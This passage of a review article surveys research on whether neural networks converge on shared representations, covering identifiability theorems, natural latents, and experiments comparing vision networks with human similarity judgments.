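Bangachev and colleagues propose instead that networks share a record of which objects have which attributes. A network might represent a fox as a combination of "furry", "wild" and a few other attributes. Different networks would use the same attributes but weight them differently. Objects with many attributes in common would then be close together in any good network, but the exact distances would vary. This could explain why image and text networks are more similar in which objects they place near each other than in the exact distances between them.

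To test the idea, they measured neighbor overlap on the features from their sparse autoencoders. The overlap was usually higher than for the original activations, especially between networks trained on different kinds of data. The result fits their account, though it doesn't rule out a role for PMI, because objects that share attributes may also tend to occur in the same places.

### The case of color

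Researchers have used color to test whether co-occurrence can produce a human-like arrangement. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues found that distances between colors in language models closely resembled the differences people perceive, and that the resemblance increased with model size. Huh and colleagues repeated the test with a somewhat different method and added images.

For text, they put 20 color words into three plain sentences each, such as "This color is red". They then computed the distances between the words in two language models, one trained to fill in missing words and the other by contrastive learning. For images, they calculated PMI directly from pixel counts, without a network. They sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels that lay within four pixels of each other in small photographs and counted how often each pair of colors occurred.

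Each set of distances was turned into a three-dimensional arrangement and compared with CIELAB, a color space designed so that equal distances correspond to equal differences in human perception. The arrangements from images and from both language models all looked roughly like CIELAB.

The image result is the more striking of the two, because people don't choose which pixels sit side by side the way they choose their words. It suggests that simple counts contain much of the information needed to arrange colors as people do. But the evidence is plots rather than calibrated scores, and the researchers first rotated, rescaled and, where it helped, flipped each arrangement to fit CIELAB as closely as possible. Some resemblance is easy to get this way with only three dimensions and 20 color words.

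Color is also an unusually favorable case because neighboring pixels often belong to the same surface, so similar colors occur together almost automatically. For objects, occurring together is a less reliable sign of similarity. People consider a fox and a cat similar even though they seldom appear in the same photograph, and a cat often appears with a sofa despite having little in common with it.

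## When can it be proved that two learners share a representation?

Several mathematicians and computer scientists have tried to replace informal arguments for convergence with proofs. Each proof depends on assumptions about the data, the learner or the training that real systems meet only roughly. The proofs also use different definitions of a shared representation. Some guarantee that the distances between items match, while others guarantee only that one representation can be computed from the other.

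### Why equal outputs are not enough

Suppose a researcher rotates all the activation vectors in one layer of a network, then changes the next layer's weights to undo the rotation. The network's outputs don't change, so nobody could distinguish the two versions by their behavior. This ambiguity is harmless for most purposes because rotation preserves the distances between vectors.

Stretching is a more serious problem. The two-unit network placed a fox at (4, 0), a cat at (4, 3) and a starfish at (0, 3), so the cat was closer to the fox than to the starfish. If the researcher triples the second unit's activations and divides its outgoing weights by three, the outputs are again unchanged, but the cat moves to (4, 9) and the starfish to (0, 9). The cat is now closer to the starfish, at a distance of 4, than to the fox, at a distance of 9.

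A representation is identifiable if all models that fit the data perfectly must share it, up to a stated class of changes. If that class contains only rotations, any two such models agree on whether the cat belongs with the fox. They may disagree if the class contains all invertible linear maps, because some of these maps stretch the representation.

### Models that give the same probabilities

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved a result for a large family of models that choose among possible answers. Each model computes the probability of answer y to input x as

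p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

Here f(x) is the activation vector in the last hidden layer, g(y) is a vector the model learned for answer y, and the sum is over all possible answers. Language models such as GPT-2, ordinary image classifiers and many contrastive learners have this form.

The theorem concerns two such models whose vectors both have M dimensions. If the models give identical probabilities for every answer to every input, and the answers are varied enough, a single invertible linear map turns one model's representation into the other's.

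The proof is short. Dividing the probabilities of two answers, a and b, cancels the sum, and taking the logarithm gives

(g(a) − g(b)) · f(x) = log [p(a | x) / p(b | x)]

The right-hand side is the same for both models, so the left-hand sides must be equal. Each pair of answers therefore gives one linear equation relating the two representations. M suitable pairs give enough equations to solve for one representation in terms of the other.

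This requires at least M + 1 possible answers. GPT-2 has enough, since it chooses among about 50,000 words and pieces of words, and its vectors have at most a few thousand numbers. A photograph classifier with 4,096 units before its 1,000 categories has too few answers, so two such classifiers could give identical probabilities without having linearly related representations.

Roeder and colleagues also tested networks that met the theorem's conditions only approximately. They trained pairs of contrastive learners on small images and used a form of canonical correlation analysis to measure how close each pair came to a linear match. The match improved during training, with more data, and as the hidden layers grew from 64 to 8,192 units. The representation always had 64 numbers, so its width can't explain the improvement. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 and found that the last layers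 matched one another much better than the three earlier layers they checked did. This fits the theorem, which covers only the last layer, although the four models have different widths and don't give identical probabilities.

### Recovering the causes of the data

Two models could share a representation that has little to do with the world. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, therefore compared a network's representation with the causes of its data. For a picture of an object, these might include the object's position, size and color, and the direction of the light. A fixed but unknown process g turns a list of causes, z, into a picture, g(z). Their main theorem makes four assumptions:

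- The causes are points on a sphere, which may have many dimensions, and every point is equally common.
- Related inputs have similar causes. If one input has causes z, the probability that the related input has causes z′ is proportional to exp(κ z · z′), where a larger κ means that related inputs are more alike.
- Different causes never produce the same picture.
- The learner is flexible enough, sees unlimited unrelated examples, and reaches the lowest possible value of its contrastive objective.

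Under these assumptions, the network recovers the causes up to a rotation or reflection and a change of scale. The proof first shows that the best learner must reproduce the true probabilities of related pairs. As in the derivation based on pointwise mutual information, this determines the dot products of the learner's activation vectors, which must equal the dot products of the causes times a constant. Only rotations and reflections of a sphere preserve all dot products, so the learner's map from causes to activations must be one of these, up to scale.

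This is stronger than a linear match because it preserves which causes are close together. It also applies across kinds of data. If one learner sees photographs and another sees depth maps of the same scenes, and each meets the assumptions, both will recover the same causes and so match each other. Captions usually fail the third assumption because many scenes fit the same short caption.

The first assumption is also unrealistic, since some combinations of causes are much more common than others. An arctic fox is more likely to appear against snow than sand. But Zimmermann and colleagues report that in controlled experiments the recovered causes were still close to a linear function of the true ones, even when the data severely violated the assumptions. They also prove a version of the result for causes that fill a region of ordinary space, such as a box, but that version generally allows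 the recovered causes to be stretched relative to the true ones.

*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to networks that learn from category labels. It assumes that each category has a central point on the sphere, that the category's members scatter around that point in a particular way, and that there are enough categories, spread widely enough. Under these assumptions, a classifier that reaches the lowest possible error on the data represents the causes up to a linear map, even though the labels don't specify position or size.

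Category labels are enough because an item near the edge of its category has some chance of belonging to a neighboring one. A classifier that gets all these probabilities right must represent where each item lies within its category.

Reizinger and colleagues checked this with simulated data, where they knew the true causes. The table shows how much of the causes' variation a linear map could recover from the classifier's representation.

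| Number of causes | Number of categories | Concentration within categories (κ) | Variation recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 10 | 99.8% |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 97.5% |
| 20 | 100 | 10 | 82.1% |
| 5 | 100 | 50 | 65.5% |

Recovery was worst when the members of each category were very similar. This may be because few items then fall near another category, so the classifier can do well without learning much about where each item lies.

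The researchers also trained networks to classify objects in several sets of images with known causes. For a standard vision network, a linear map's predictions correlated with the true causes at 0.71 to 0.99. In ImageNet photographs, a linear classifier detected most of the human-annotated attributes better than chance. The ImageNet result is weaker support because those attributes probably aren't the true causes of the photographs, and some, such as brightness, could be read even from an untrained network.

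### Nearly equal predictions can hide large differences

These theorems assume perfect predictions or a perfectly minimized objective, which no real network achieves. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that two models from the family Roeder and colleagues studied can make nearly identical predictions without having nearly matching representations.

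Their counterexample starts with a model whose answer vectors, g(y), point in different directions. A second model swaps some of these directions and moves each input's representation along with its correct answer. Both models still pick the same answers, but each answer has different neighbors in the second model. The researchers then lengthen all the answer vectors, which makes both models more confident. As the probability of the chosen answer approaches 1, the differences between the two models' probabilities shrink toward zero, while their representations stay as different as before.

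When the length of the answer vectors was increased from 3 to 18 in a simulation, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. But the average canonical correlation between the representations stayed at about 0.001, where 1 would be a perfect linear match.

The proof by Roeder and colleagues shows why this can happen. It uses the ratio between the probabilities of any two answers, including very unlikely ones. Suppose two models are both almost certain that a picture shows a fox. One gives "cat" a probability of one in a million and "truck" one in a billion, and the other does the reverse. The usual measures of error are nearly the same for both models, but their ratios of "cat" to "truck" differ by a factor of a million. These ratios show whether a model treats a fox as more like a cat or a truck.

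Nielsen and colleagues found a similar rearrangement in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Trucks lay between cars and ships in one network, but between cars and horses in another with nearly the same test error. The networks had only two dimensions for the ten categories, which probably makes such rearrangements more common. Their predictions also differed considerably, with a divergence of about 1.1. The experiment shows that equal performance doesn't guarantee similar representations, but it isn't a practical example of networks that have dissimilar representations despite nearly equal predictions.

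The researchers also define a stricter way to compare predictions, which gives weight to the log probabilities of unlikely answers. If two models differ by at most ε on this comparison, then one measure of the dissimilarity between their representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions in each representation. A dissimilarity of 1 already indicates a poor match, so the limit is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M). For a representation with 768 dimensions, ε would have to be below about 0.0007. The predictions of their CIFAR-10 networks were not close enough for the limit to be informative, even with two dimensions. In simpler simulated tasks, wider networks made more similar predictions on this comparison and also had more similar representations.

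A proof about individual features has a similar difficulty. Dhimoila and colleagues show that two systems can be translated into each other if and only if their features match, provided that each system's features reconstruct its activations exactly and no two combinations of features produce the same activations. Sparse autoencoders don't strictly meet the second condition because they have many more features than the activations have dimensions, and the equivalence failed in experiments.

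### Which solution does training reach?

Even if many representations allow equally good predictions, two networks may match because training leads both to the same one. In *When Representations Align*, van Rossem and Saxe (2024) developed an approximate theory of how this could happen. They follow only two training examples and assume the network is flexible enough that the details of its design don't matter.

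When two examples start close together in a representation, changing the output for one also changes it for the other. If both should have the same output, moving them together helps the network learn. If they should have different outputs, the network has to move them apart. For a network that starts with small weights, the theory predicts the final distance between the examples:

distance² = c × (distance between inputs) × (distance between target outputs)

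The constant c depends on how quickly the layers before and after the representation learn. The random starting weights don't appear in the formula, so networks of different designs should arrange the examples the same way, up to scale. But if the starting weights are large, the final arrangement depends on their random values.

After van Rossem and Saxe fitted two constants for each network, the theory closely matched how networks of several designs trained on two examples. In a task with four examples, it correctly predicted that examples with the same output would merge in a 20-layer network, but only one of the two pairs merged in a two-layer network. For 100 handwritten digits, the correlation between predicted and actual distances was 0.70, but it fell to 0.51 without pairs of the same digit. The researchers acknowledge that they have no clear way to extend the theory to large datasets.

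The formula also suggests why training on category labels might not produce a human-like arrangement. In the usual labeling scheme, the target outputs for "fox", "cat" and "starfish" are all equally far apart. If the formula held for such a network, only pixel similarity would determine whether the fox ended up nearer the cat or the starfish.

The proof by Ziyin and Chuang for deep linear networks gives a more exact account of how training chooses among solutions. Stochastic gradient descent updates the weights using a few examples at a time, and its finite, noisy steps have roughly the same effect as minimizing

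average error + η × average squared size of the gradient

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The gradient measures how strongly the error responds to small changes in the weights. Many solutions have the same error, so the second term decides among them.

When the researcher stretched the layer's second unit, the outputs stayed the same, but the gradients became larger for the next layer's weights and smaller for the weights before the stretched layer. The total size of the gradients is smallest at a particular balance between the two. In these networks, every solution with this balance has the same representation, up to rotation and scale. Ziyin and Chuang point out that this result doesn't rely on larger networks, multiple tasks or a preference for simpler functions, since all the solutions compute the same function.

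The theorem applies to networks with different inputs only if an invertible linear map turns one set of inputs into the other. Both networks must also learn the same labels, and recoding the labels can destroy the match between their representations. The label requirement seriously limits the theorem's use in comparing image classifiers with language models, whose outputs are very different.

*Neural Thermodynamics* reports that two six-layer linear networks trained on randomly transformed handwritten digits had perfectly matching representations at every pair of layers. This agrees with the theorem but also shows how special the setting is. Their middle layers only rotate the representation, whereas different layers of practical networks usually do different things.

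Shi and colleagues studied an even simpler case, a linear autoencoder, which compresses its input with one matrix and reconstructs it with another. The second matrix can undo any stretching by the first. In idealized training with infinitely small steps, the initial difference in scale between the matrices never disappears, so two networks with different random starts will almost certainly have a CKA below 1, however much data they receive. Using weight decay or requiring the two matrices to mirror each other removes this freedom and makes the distances agree.

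Their experiments with linear autoencoders supported this. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, none of the 48 pairs of networks met the thresholds for matching neighbors, distances or CKA at any finite sample size. With weight decay, the networks matched reliably at about 4,000 examples or more.

This seems to contradict Ziyin and Chuang, who find that weight decay prevents convergence, but their networks receive differently transformed inputs. Weight decay spreads the undoing of the transformation across all the layers, so the middle layers still partly reflect each network's particular inputs. The two autoencoders receive the same kind of input, so they have no such difference. Whether weight decay makes networks more alike may therefore depend on whether they learn from the same kind of data.

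### Different contrastive objectives

Shi and colleagues also analyzed two contrastive objectives in an idealized world with a finite number of items. One objective, InfoNCE, is the kind that Zimmermann and colleagues studied. The other, the spectral contrastive loss, leads the learner to fit probability ratios directly instead of their logarithms. With enough data, learners with these objectives agree on the order of all the distances but not on the distances themselves. If D is a squared distance for the first learner, the second learner's squared distance approaches

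2 × (1 − exp(−D / 2t))

where t is a setting of the first objective called the temperature. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 become about 1.26 and 1.73. The larger distance is still larger, but it is no longer twice the smaller one. Neighbor overlap would be perfect in this case, while CKA would stay below 1.

In a simulation that met the theorem's assumptions, none of the 96 pairs of learners agreed on the exact order of all distances among eight test items after 268 million examples, but 94 did after 17 billion. Agreement took this many examples partly because the test is so strict that one swapped pair of nearly equal distances counts as a failure.

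Networks trained on small computer-generated images did not behave this way. After training on 500,000 images, all 64 pairs of networks with different objectives failed the test for matching neighbors. According to the theorem, a curve relating the two sets of distances should account for all of the mismatch that a straight line leaves, but the best curve removed a median of only 15%. Changing the objective apparently changed both which items the networks treated as similar and the spacing between them.

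Some predictions from the autoencoder theorem also failed in networks trained on images from the same computer-generated collection. Weight decay did make the compared representations match in distance and neighbors. But the researchers had also predicted that networks without weight decay wouldn't reliably agree on neighbors, and with 250,000 images they agreed in all 96 pairs. Starting from small weights helped less than expected. The theorems identify real influences on a representation, but they don't yet predict how strong those influences will be in practical networks.

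### Natural abstractions

The natural abstraction hypothesis is based on a claim about the physical world rather than about a particular kind of network. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed that most details of a physical system have no effect on things far away from it, so a fairly small summary is enough for most predictions. For a gas in a container, the temperature and pressure are far more useful than the position of every molecule. According to the hypothesis, many kinds of minds, including people and AI systems, will learn roughly the same summaries.

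Wentworth and David Lorell later made part of this idea precise with what they call natural latents. A latent is a variable that a learner doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it observes. It is natural for a system with several parts if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** Once the latent is known, the parts provide no further information about one another.
- **Redundancy:** The latent can be recovered from different subsets of the parts. In the simplest version, there are two parts, and either one is enough.

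Suppose two learners agree on the probabilities of everything they can observe, but explain their observations with different latents. If the first learner's latent meets the redundancy condition and the second learner's meets the mediation condition, then the second latent determines the first.

To see why, suppose we know the value of the second latent. The two parts are then independent, so anything calculated from one is independent of anything calculated from the other. But we can calculate the first latent from either part, and the two answers must always agree. Independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so the first latent must have a single value once the second is known. If both latents meet both conditions, each determines the other.

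### Flipping a coin of unknown bias

Suppose a coin lands heads either 40% or 60% of the time, and nobody knows which. Two learners see 1,000 flips, divided into two groups of 500. The first learner uses the coin's bias as its latent. Given the bias, the flips are independent, so the mediation condition holds. Either group alone is also almost enough to determine the bias. A group should contain about 200 heads if the coin is the 40% kind and about 300 if it is the 60% kind, so guessing from whether heads or tails came up more often would be wrong less than once in 100,000 tries.

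The second learner explains the flips by the factory that made the coin. Two of the four possible factories make only 40% coins, and the other two make only 60% coins. Knowing the factory also makes the flips independent, so this latent meets the mediation condition. It also determines the bias, as the theorem requires. But the bias doesn't determine the factory, and no number of flips could distinguish two factories that make the same kind of coin, so the factory is not a natural latent. The second learner therefore has the information to understand the first learner's concept, but the first lacks the information to understand the second's.

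The choice of parts matters, since a single flip gives very little information about the bias. The example also fits the conditions less well if the bias can be any number. The flips would still be independent given the exact bias, but 5,000 flips of a nearly fair coin would reveal it only to within about 1.4 percentage points. The bias rounded to the nearest 10 points would usually be easy to recover, but the flips would no longer be quite independent given the rounded value, because each group would still contain information about the digits lost in rounding. Wentworth and Lorell therefore also prove approximate versions of their results, in which small violations of the conditions allow only small errors in translating between latents.

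### Would real learners use these summaries?

In a 2023 critique of the natural abstraction work, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner argued that the theorems available at the time described information in the world but didn't show that people or AI systems would learn to represent it. Some results held only in an infinite limit, with no guarantee about how well they would approximate a finite system. The critics also found that the work included few experiments and that some of its central claims were imprecise.

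The work on natural latents, most of which came later, answers part of this critique. It directly compares two learners and bounds the error when the conditions hold approximately. But it doesn't show that trained networks have latents that meet the conditions, or that everyday human concepts meet them. The coin example is easy because we know how the data arose and how to divide it into parts. For a concept such as "animal", it is much less clear what the parts should be, or whether each part alone would be enough to recover the concept.

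The requirement that both learners agree on all the probabilities is also hard to meet. Nielsen and colleagues' counterexample suggests caution about approximate agreement. However, their result is about the geometry of a representation, whereas natural latents concern the information one variable carries about another.

### When one learner is a human

Most of these theorems can't be applied directly to a person. The result by Roeder and colleagues compares two models that assign probabilities to the same set of answers, but people don't assign a probability to each of 50,000 words and word pieces before they speak. The results on training depend on particular procedures, and nobody knows exactly what procedure or objective the brain uses. People also learn from touch, movement and conversation, so the data for a network trained on photographs isn't just a transformed version of the data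 people receive.

Recovering the causes of the data wouldn't guarantee that a network and a person share a representation either. A photograph's background color is as much a cause of its pixels as the animal's species is. A network could represent both perfectly and still put more weight on the background, while a person asked for the odd one out would put more weight on the species. Their representations might then differ only by stretching, but that would be enough for the network to group the fox with the starfish.

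Natural latents are the most promising of these ideas for comparing people with networks, because the theorem doesn't depend on how either one learns. If a person and a network had the same observations and agreed on their probabilities, a human concept that met the redundancy condition could be computed from a network latent that met the mediation condition. This would help a researcher looking for the concept in the network. But the calculation might be complicated, and the theorem doesn't determine how far apart the network places a fox and a cat.

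## Which training conditions bring a vision network closer to human similarity judgments?

No theory yet predicts which training conditions work best, so researchers compare trained networks with human judgments. Most studies test networks that others have already trained and released. This lets researchers compare dozens at once with little computation, but such networks usually differ in several ways. CLIP, for example, was trained on 400 million images with captions, while many networks trained without captions used only 1.3 million images. If CLIP matches people better, either the captions or the number of images could be the reason. A controlled experiment avoids this problem by training new networks that differ in only one respect. Such experiments are rarer because training takes much more computation than testing.

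### Accuracy, design and size

In *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, Muttenthaler and colleagues found that networks that classify photographs better are barely more likely to agree with people about the odd one out. Across a wide range of ready-made networks, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and odd-one-out accuracy was only 0.099.

Architecture (the design of the layers) made little difference either. Networks with different designs but the same training objective had similar odd-one-out accuracy, even though some were much better at classifying ImageNet photographs. Networks with more parameters did not match people better. The results were similar for two sets of judgments from the arrangement task, so they don't depend on the odd-one-out task.

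*Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2024) compared three vision transformers, each in a 12-layer base version and a 24-layer large version. ViT first learned to classify images, while BEiT and data2vec first learned to fill in hidden parts of them. The table gives odd-one-out accuracy in the last layer, before and after further training on ImageNet's 1,000 category labels.

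| Network | Base, before | Large, before | Base, after | Large, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 34.7% | 34.5% | 41.3% | 44.5% |
| BEiT | 37.0% | 37.0% | 38.3% | 36.3% |
| data2vec | 41.2% | 41.8% | 33.8% | 35.4% |

Before the further training, doubling the number of layers changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. The labels helped ViT, hurt data2vec and made little difference to BEiT. All these figures are low (guessing would give 33.3%), partly because they come from the last layer. The match with people peaked around the middle layers of these networks, so a study that tests only the last layer could underestimate how human-like a network is.

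### When size does seem to matter

*Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2023) compared 86 networks with people who were learning a rule from THINGS photographs rather than judging similarity. In one task, 91 people made 120 choices about which of two dinosaurs with different tastes should get a pictured object, and found out after each choice whether they were right. In the other, 82 people made 60 choices between two pictures, and saw after each choice how many points each picture was worth. The answers depended on how metallic, food-related or animal-related the objects were, which participants had to work out. No picture appeared twice, so they couldn't memorize the answers.

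To simulate a participant's learning with a network, the researchers gave a linear model the network's activation vectors for the pictures the participant had already seen, along with the correct answers. The model then predicted the answer for the next picture, and the researchers measured how well its predictions accounted for the participant's choices. Nearly every network did better than chance. CLIP networks took the top seven places in the first task and the top six in the second.

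The researchers then looked for properties associated with a better match. The first row of the table includes language models, which received the objects' names instead of pictures. The other rows cover only networks that process images.

| Property of the network | Correlation with the match to human choices |
|---|---|
| Similarity to the human-derived THINGS dimensions (CKA) | 0.67 |
| Number of training images | 0.52 |
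| Number of parameters | 0.48 |
| Separation between classes of objects | 0.29 |
| Number of dimensions the representation effectively uses | −0.32 |

The correlation with size contradicts the earlier findings. Demircan and colleagues suggest that size matters more in tasks that demand more of people. That is possible, but they pooled very different networks, and the larger ones may also have had more training data or a better objective. They name this kind of overlap as their main limitation. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the effect of size more fairly by comparing networks within the same family.

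Larger networks match people less well on another kind of judgment, how visible distortions such as noise are in a photograph. In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?*, Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025) used 25 photographs with 24 kinds of distortion at five strengths, and checked whether a network placed a distorted copy farther from the original when people noticed the difference more. The networks came from a collection whose makers had systematically varied size and training, so the study is closer to a controlled experiment than most comparisons of ready-made networks.

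Larger networks matched human judgments less closely at every dataset size. Increasing the number of different training images from 1.3 million to 13 million made little difference, but showing the same images more times weakened the match. Stronger data augmentation, which alters the training images to make a network less sensitive to superficial changes, also weakened it. This makes sense because a network that learns to ignore a change will represent the original and altered images similarly, even if people can easily see the difference. These findings are compatible with the odd-one-out results, since a person can notice that a photograph of a fox is blurry and still group it with a cat.

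### More images, or different ones

Muttenthaler and colleagues found that networks trained on larger and more varied collections than ImageNet generally matched people better. The difference was clearest after they fitted a linear map from each network's representation to human choices. After this fitting, the networks trained on images and text, and one trained on JFT-3B, a huge private collection of labeled images, matched between 60% and 61.5% of human choices, against a ceiling of about 67%.

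The image and text networks had learned from between 400 million and 6.6 billion images, yet they all scored about the same. The researchers concluded that more data was unlikely to close the remaining gap. Networks trained on EcoSet, a collection of photographs chosen partly to make networks more human-like, matched human judgments less well than those trained on ImageNet.

How well networks matched human judgments also varied by concept. Muttenthaler and colleagues sorted the triplets by the property that made two of the objects seem alike. Networks captured food and animals well, at least after the linear map, but did worse on sports equipment and objects associated with royalty. Networks trained on the largest datasets did much better than the rest on sports equipment. But on vehicles, networks trained on images and text were among the worst before the linear map.

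In *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models*, Linhardt, Morik and colleagues (2024) found that a network can learn from billions of images without becoming especially human-like. They tested three versions of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model that learns by removing noise from images. All three were trained on LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion captioned images. Even their best layers reached only 43% to 45% odd-one-out accuracy, about the same as networks trained without labels on ImageNet. A linear map fitted to human choices raised the scores, but only to slightly above those of networks trained on far less data.

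Stable Diffusion can also take in text while it processes a picture. When the researchers gave it the name of the object, its match with human similarity judgments stayed fairly stable however much noise they added. This isn't very surprising, because the name identifies what the noisy picture shows.

### What the network has to learn

Stable Diffusion's low scores suggest that the training objective matters as well as the data. Muttenthaler and colleagues found better evidence for this by comparing networks with the same design, a 50-layer ResNet, trained with different objectives. The networks' odd-one-out accuracy varied substantially.

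Among networks trained without labels, those that used contrastive learning, such as SimCLR, agreed most with human similarity judgments. These networks learn to match altered versions of the same photograph and to separate different photographs. Networks that learn only to match the altered versions agreed less with people, even though they were better at classifying ImageNet photographs. Networks trained to solve jigsaw puzzles or detect how far an image was rotated agreed least.

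Learning to reconstruct an image also seems to produce a poor match. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) used RSA to compare pretrained networks with the THINGS judgments. Contrastive networks and most networks trained on labels scored around 0.4, but MAE, which fills in hidden parts of images, scored about 0.1. To reconstruct an image, a network has to keep details such as the exact color of each patch, and these matter little when people decide whether a fox is more like a cat or a starfish. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that such networks represent concepts best in the middle layers and return to visual detail toward the end, which would explain why their match with human judgments peaks in the middle.

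Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, examined which properties networks share and whether those properties matter to people. For each of 162 networks, they used 50 dimensions to summarize how the network groups photographs. Some dimensions correspond to a concept such as food, others to a color or texture, and some to nothing recognizable. They then measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other networks. Networks whose dimensions were more widely shared tended to predict human odd-one-out choices better, with a correlation of 0.76.

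Mahner and colleagues found that no single training condition accounts for how widely a network's dimensions are shared. Size, for example, had almost no correlation with it. The conditions may still matter, because some comparisons involved so few networks (nine or ten) that even a large effect could fail to reach statistical significance. Among 23 networks with the same design and training images, the training objective had a clear effect. Networks that learned to classify objects or scenes had the most widely shared dimensions, and those that learned simple two-dimensional tasks, such as removing noise, had the fewest. The study tested how the training conditions relate to shared dimensions, not directly to human judgments.

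### Do captions make a network more human-like?

Captions could help a network learn which differences between images people find worth mentioning. *Language modulates vision* (2025) supports this idea with a comparison of three pretrained networks against people's ratings of how related objects are. On three datasets, the match was lowest for a network trained only on images, higher for one trained on category labels, and highest for CLIP, which was trained on images paired with captions.

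Takahashi and colleagues wanted to know whether networks match people only on broad categories or also on finer distinctions. RSA can't easily distinguish these cases, because a network that only separates animals from vehicles can score about as well as one that also arranges the animals as people do. CLIP networks scored around 0.5, only slightly above most other networks.

They therefore used a harder test that hid the objects' identities. An algorithm received one table of distances between objects based on human judgments and another from a network, then matched the objects using only the pattern of distances. With 1,854 objects, random matching would be right about 0.05% of the time.

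This test separated the networks much more clearly:

| Training | Correct object, best networks | Correct broad category, best networks |
|---|---|---|
| Images with captions (CLIP) | About 20% | About 50% |
| Category labels | About 10% | Above 40% |
| Images only | Chance | Chance (about 15%) |

The networks trained only on images represented objects somewhat as people do. When the researchers clustered each network's objects, the contrastive networks recovered human categories such as animals and vehicles about as well as networks trained on labels. But the contrastive networks apparently lacked the finer structure that the algorithm needed to match the objects.

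However, a failure on this test is hard to interpret because the algorithm can return a poor solution even when a better one exists. For several CLIP networks, the solution with the closest fit between distances was no more accurate than chance, although the search had also found solutions with many more correct matches. The CLIP networks were also trained on different data from the others, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of captions.

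In a more controlled comparison, Demircan and colleagues tested networks trained on the same 15 million captioned images. One group learned to match images with captions, as CLIP does. Another trained on the images alone with SimCLR's objective, and a third combined the two objectives. At every network size, the networks trained with captions predicted human learning better than those trained on images alone, and those trained with both objectives did best.

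In the same experiment, however, the SimCLR networks were closer by CKA to the THINGS dimensions, which come from odd-one-out judgments. They also separated classes of objects better. Captions therefore seem to make it easier for a linear model to learn what people learn, without necessarily bringing the network's overall arrangement of objects closer to theirs. Demircan and colleagues add that the comparison isn't entirely equal even with the same images, because a caption contains information that an altered copy of the image doesn't.

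In a second controlled experiment on the effect of captions, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *Data or Language Supervision*) trained CLIP on images with captions and DINO on images alone. Both networks started from scratch and had the same design and the same 10 million images. A simple classifier using either network's representations named ImageNet categories about equally well (65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO). The researchers then looked for pairs of images whose representations were very similar in one network but not in the other.

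CLIP tended to group images that showed the same kind of object or contained the same written words, even if they looked different. DINO was more likely to group images with similar colors or styles. CLIP also distinguished car models more accurately, at 74.7% against DINO's 54.1%. Liu and colleagues didn't compare either network with human judgments. But people doing the odd-one-out task rely more on what objects are than on how they look, so grouping by kind of object should usually bring a network closer to their judgments.

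### Eight classes instead of 1,000

While captions add detail to what a network learns from each image, another approach removes detail from the labels. ImageNet gives separate labels to different breeds of dog but has no label for dogs in general. Peterson, Soulos and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels* that such labels often do not match the categories people use, and that children may hear both "dog" and "Dalmatian" for the same animal. When they trained networks with labels at several levels of generality, the networks reproduced well-known patterns in how people generalize.

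Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, replaced the fine labels with much broader ones. They used an already trained network, called the source, to sort ImageNet's 1.26 million photographs into classes:

1. Record the source network's activation vector for every photograph, and scale all the vectors to the same length.
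2. Find the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. These directions are called principal components.
3. Divide the photographs at the median of the first component, so that half fall on each side. This gives two classes.
4. Divide all the photographs again at the median of the second component. Each photograph is now on one of two sides twice over, which gives four classes. A third division gives eight, and a sixth gives 64.

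With CLIP as the source, the first component separates natural things from manufactured ones, and the second runs from big cats to fruit on branches. Photographs of neither cats nor fruit, such as those of trucks, also fall on one side of this second division, so the classes are broad and varied. With eight classes, each contained between about 94,000 and 221,000 photographs.

Mehta and Bonner then trained new networks from random weights to predict these classes. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on the original 1,000 categories. The photographs, training procedure and design were identical except for the number of output units. Their main design resembled AlexNet, an early photograph classifier, and they trained each version from three random starts.

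They compared the networks with the THINGS judgments by ranked RSA, using the 66 numbers per object that Hebart and colleagues had fitted to people's choices. They selected each network's best layer using 370 objects and calculated its score on the other 1,484, so choosing the layer couldn't inflate the score.

Networks trained on as few as eight classes matched human judgments substantially better than those trained on 1,000. With eight CLIP-derived classes, the improvement appeared in all ten broad groups of objects and for 82% of individual objects. It was largest for living things and smallest for body parts and clothing. In three newer designs, including a vision transformer, networks trained on coarse labels matched human judgments at least as well as those trained on fine ones, although the researchers trained only one network for each condition.

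The eight-class network, though simple, also matched human judgments better than every ready-made network Mehta and Bonner tested, including DINOv3 and CLIP itself. But they didn't test whether its lead was statistically significant, and the ready-made networks also differed in their designs and data. The comparison with 1,000-class training is more informative because only the labels changed.

Networks trained with coarse labels on 10,000 images, about 1% of the training set, matched human similarity judgments better than a 1,000-class network trained on the full set. However, they benefited indirectly from much more data. The coarse labels came from CLIP, which had learned from hundreds of millions of images, and the researchers used all of ImageNet to define the classes.

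One likely reason for the improvement is that ordinary labels treat all categories as equally different. If a fox and a cat belong to the same broad class, training encourages the network to represent them similarly. Consistent with this, the networks trained on broad classes formed distinct clusters of animals, food and vehicles, much as human judgments do, while the 1,000-class network spread these categories out more evenly.

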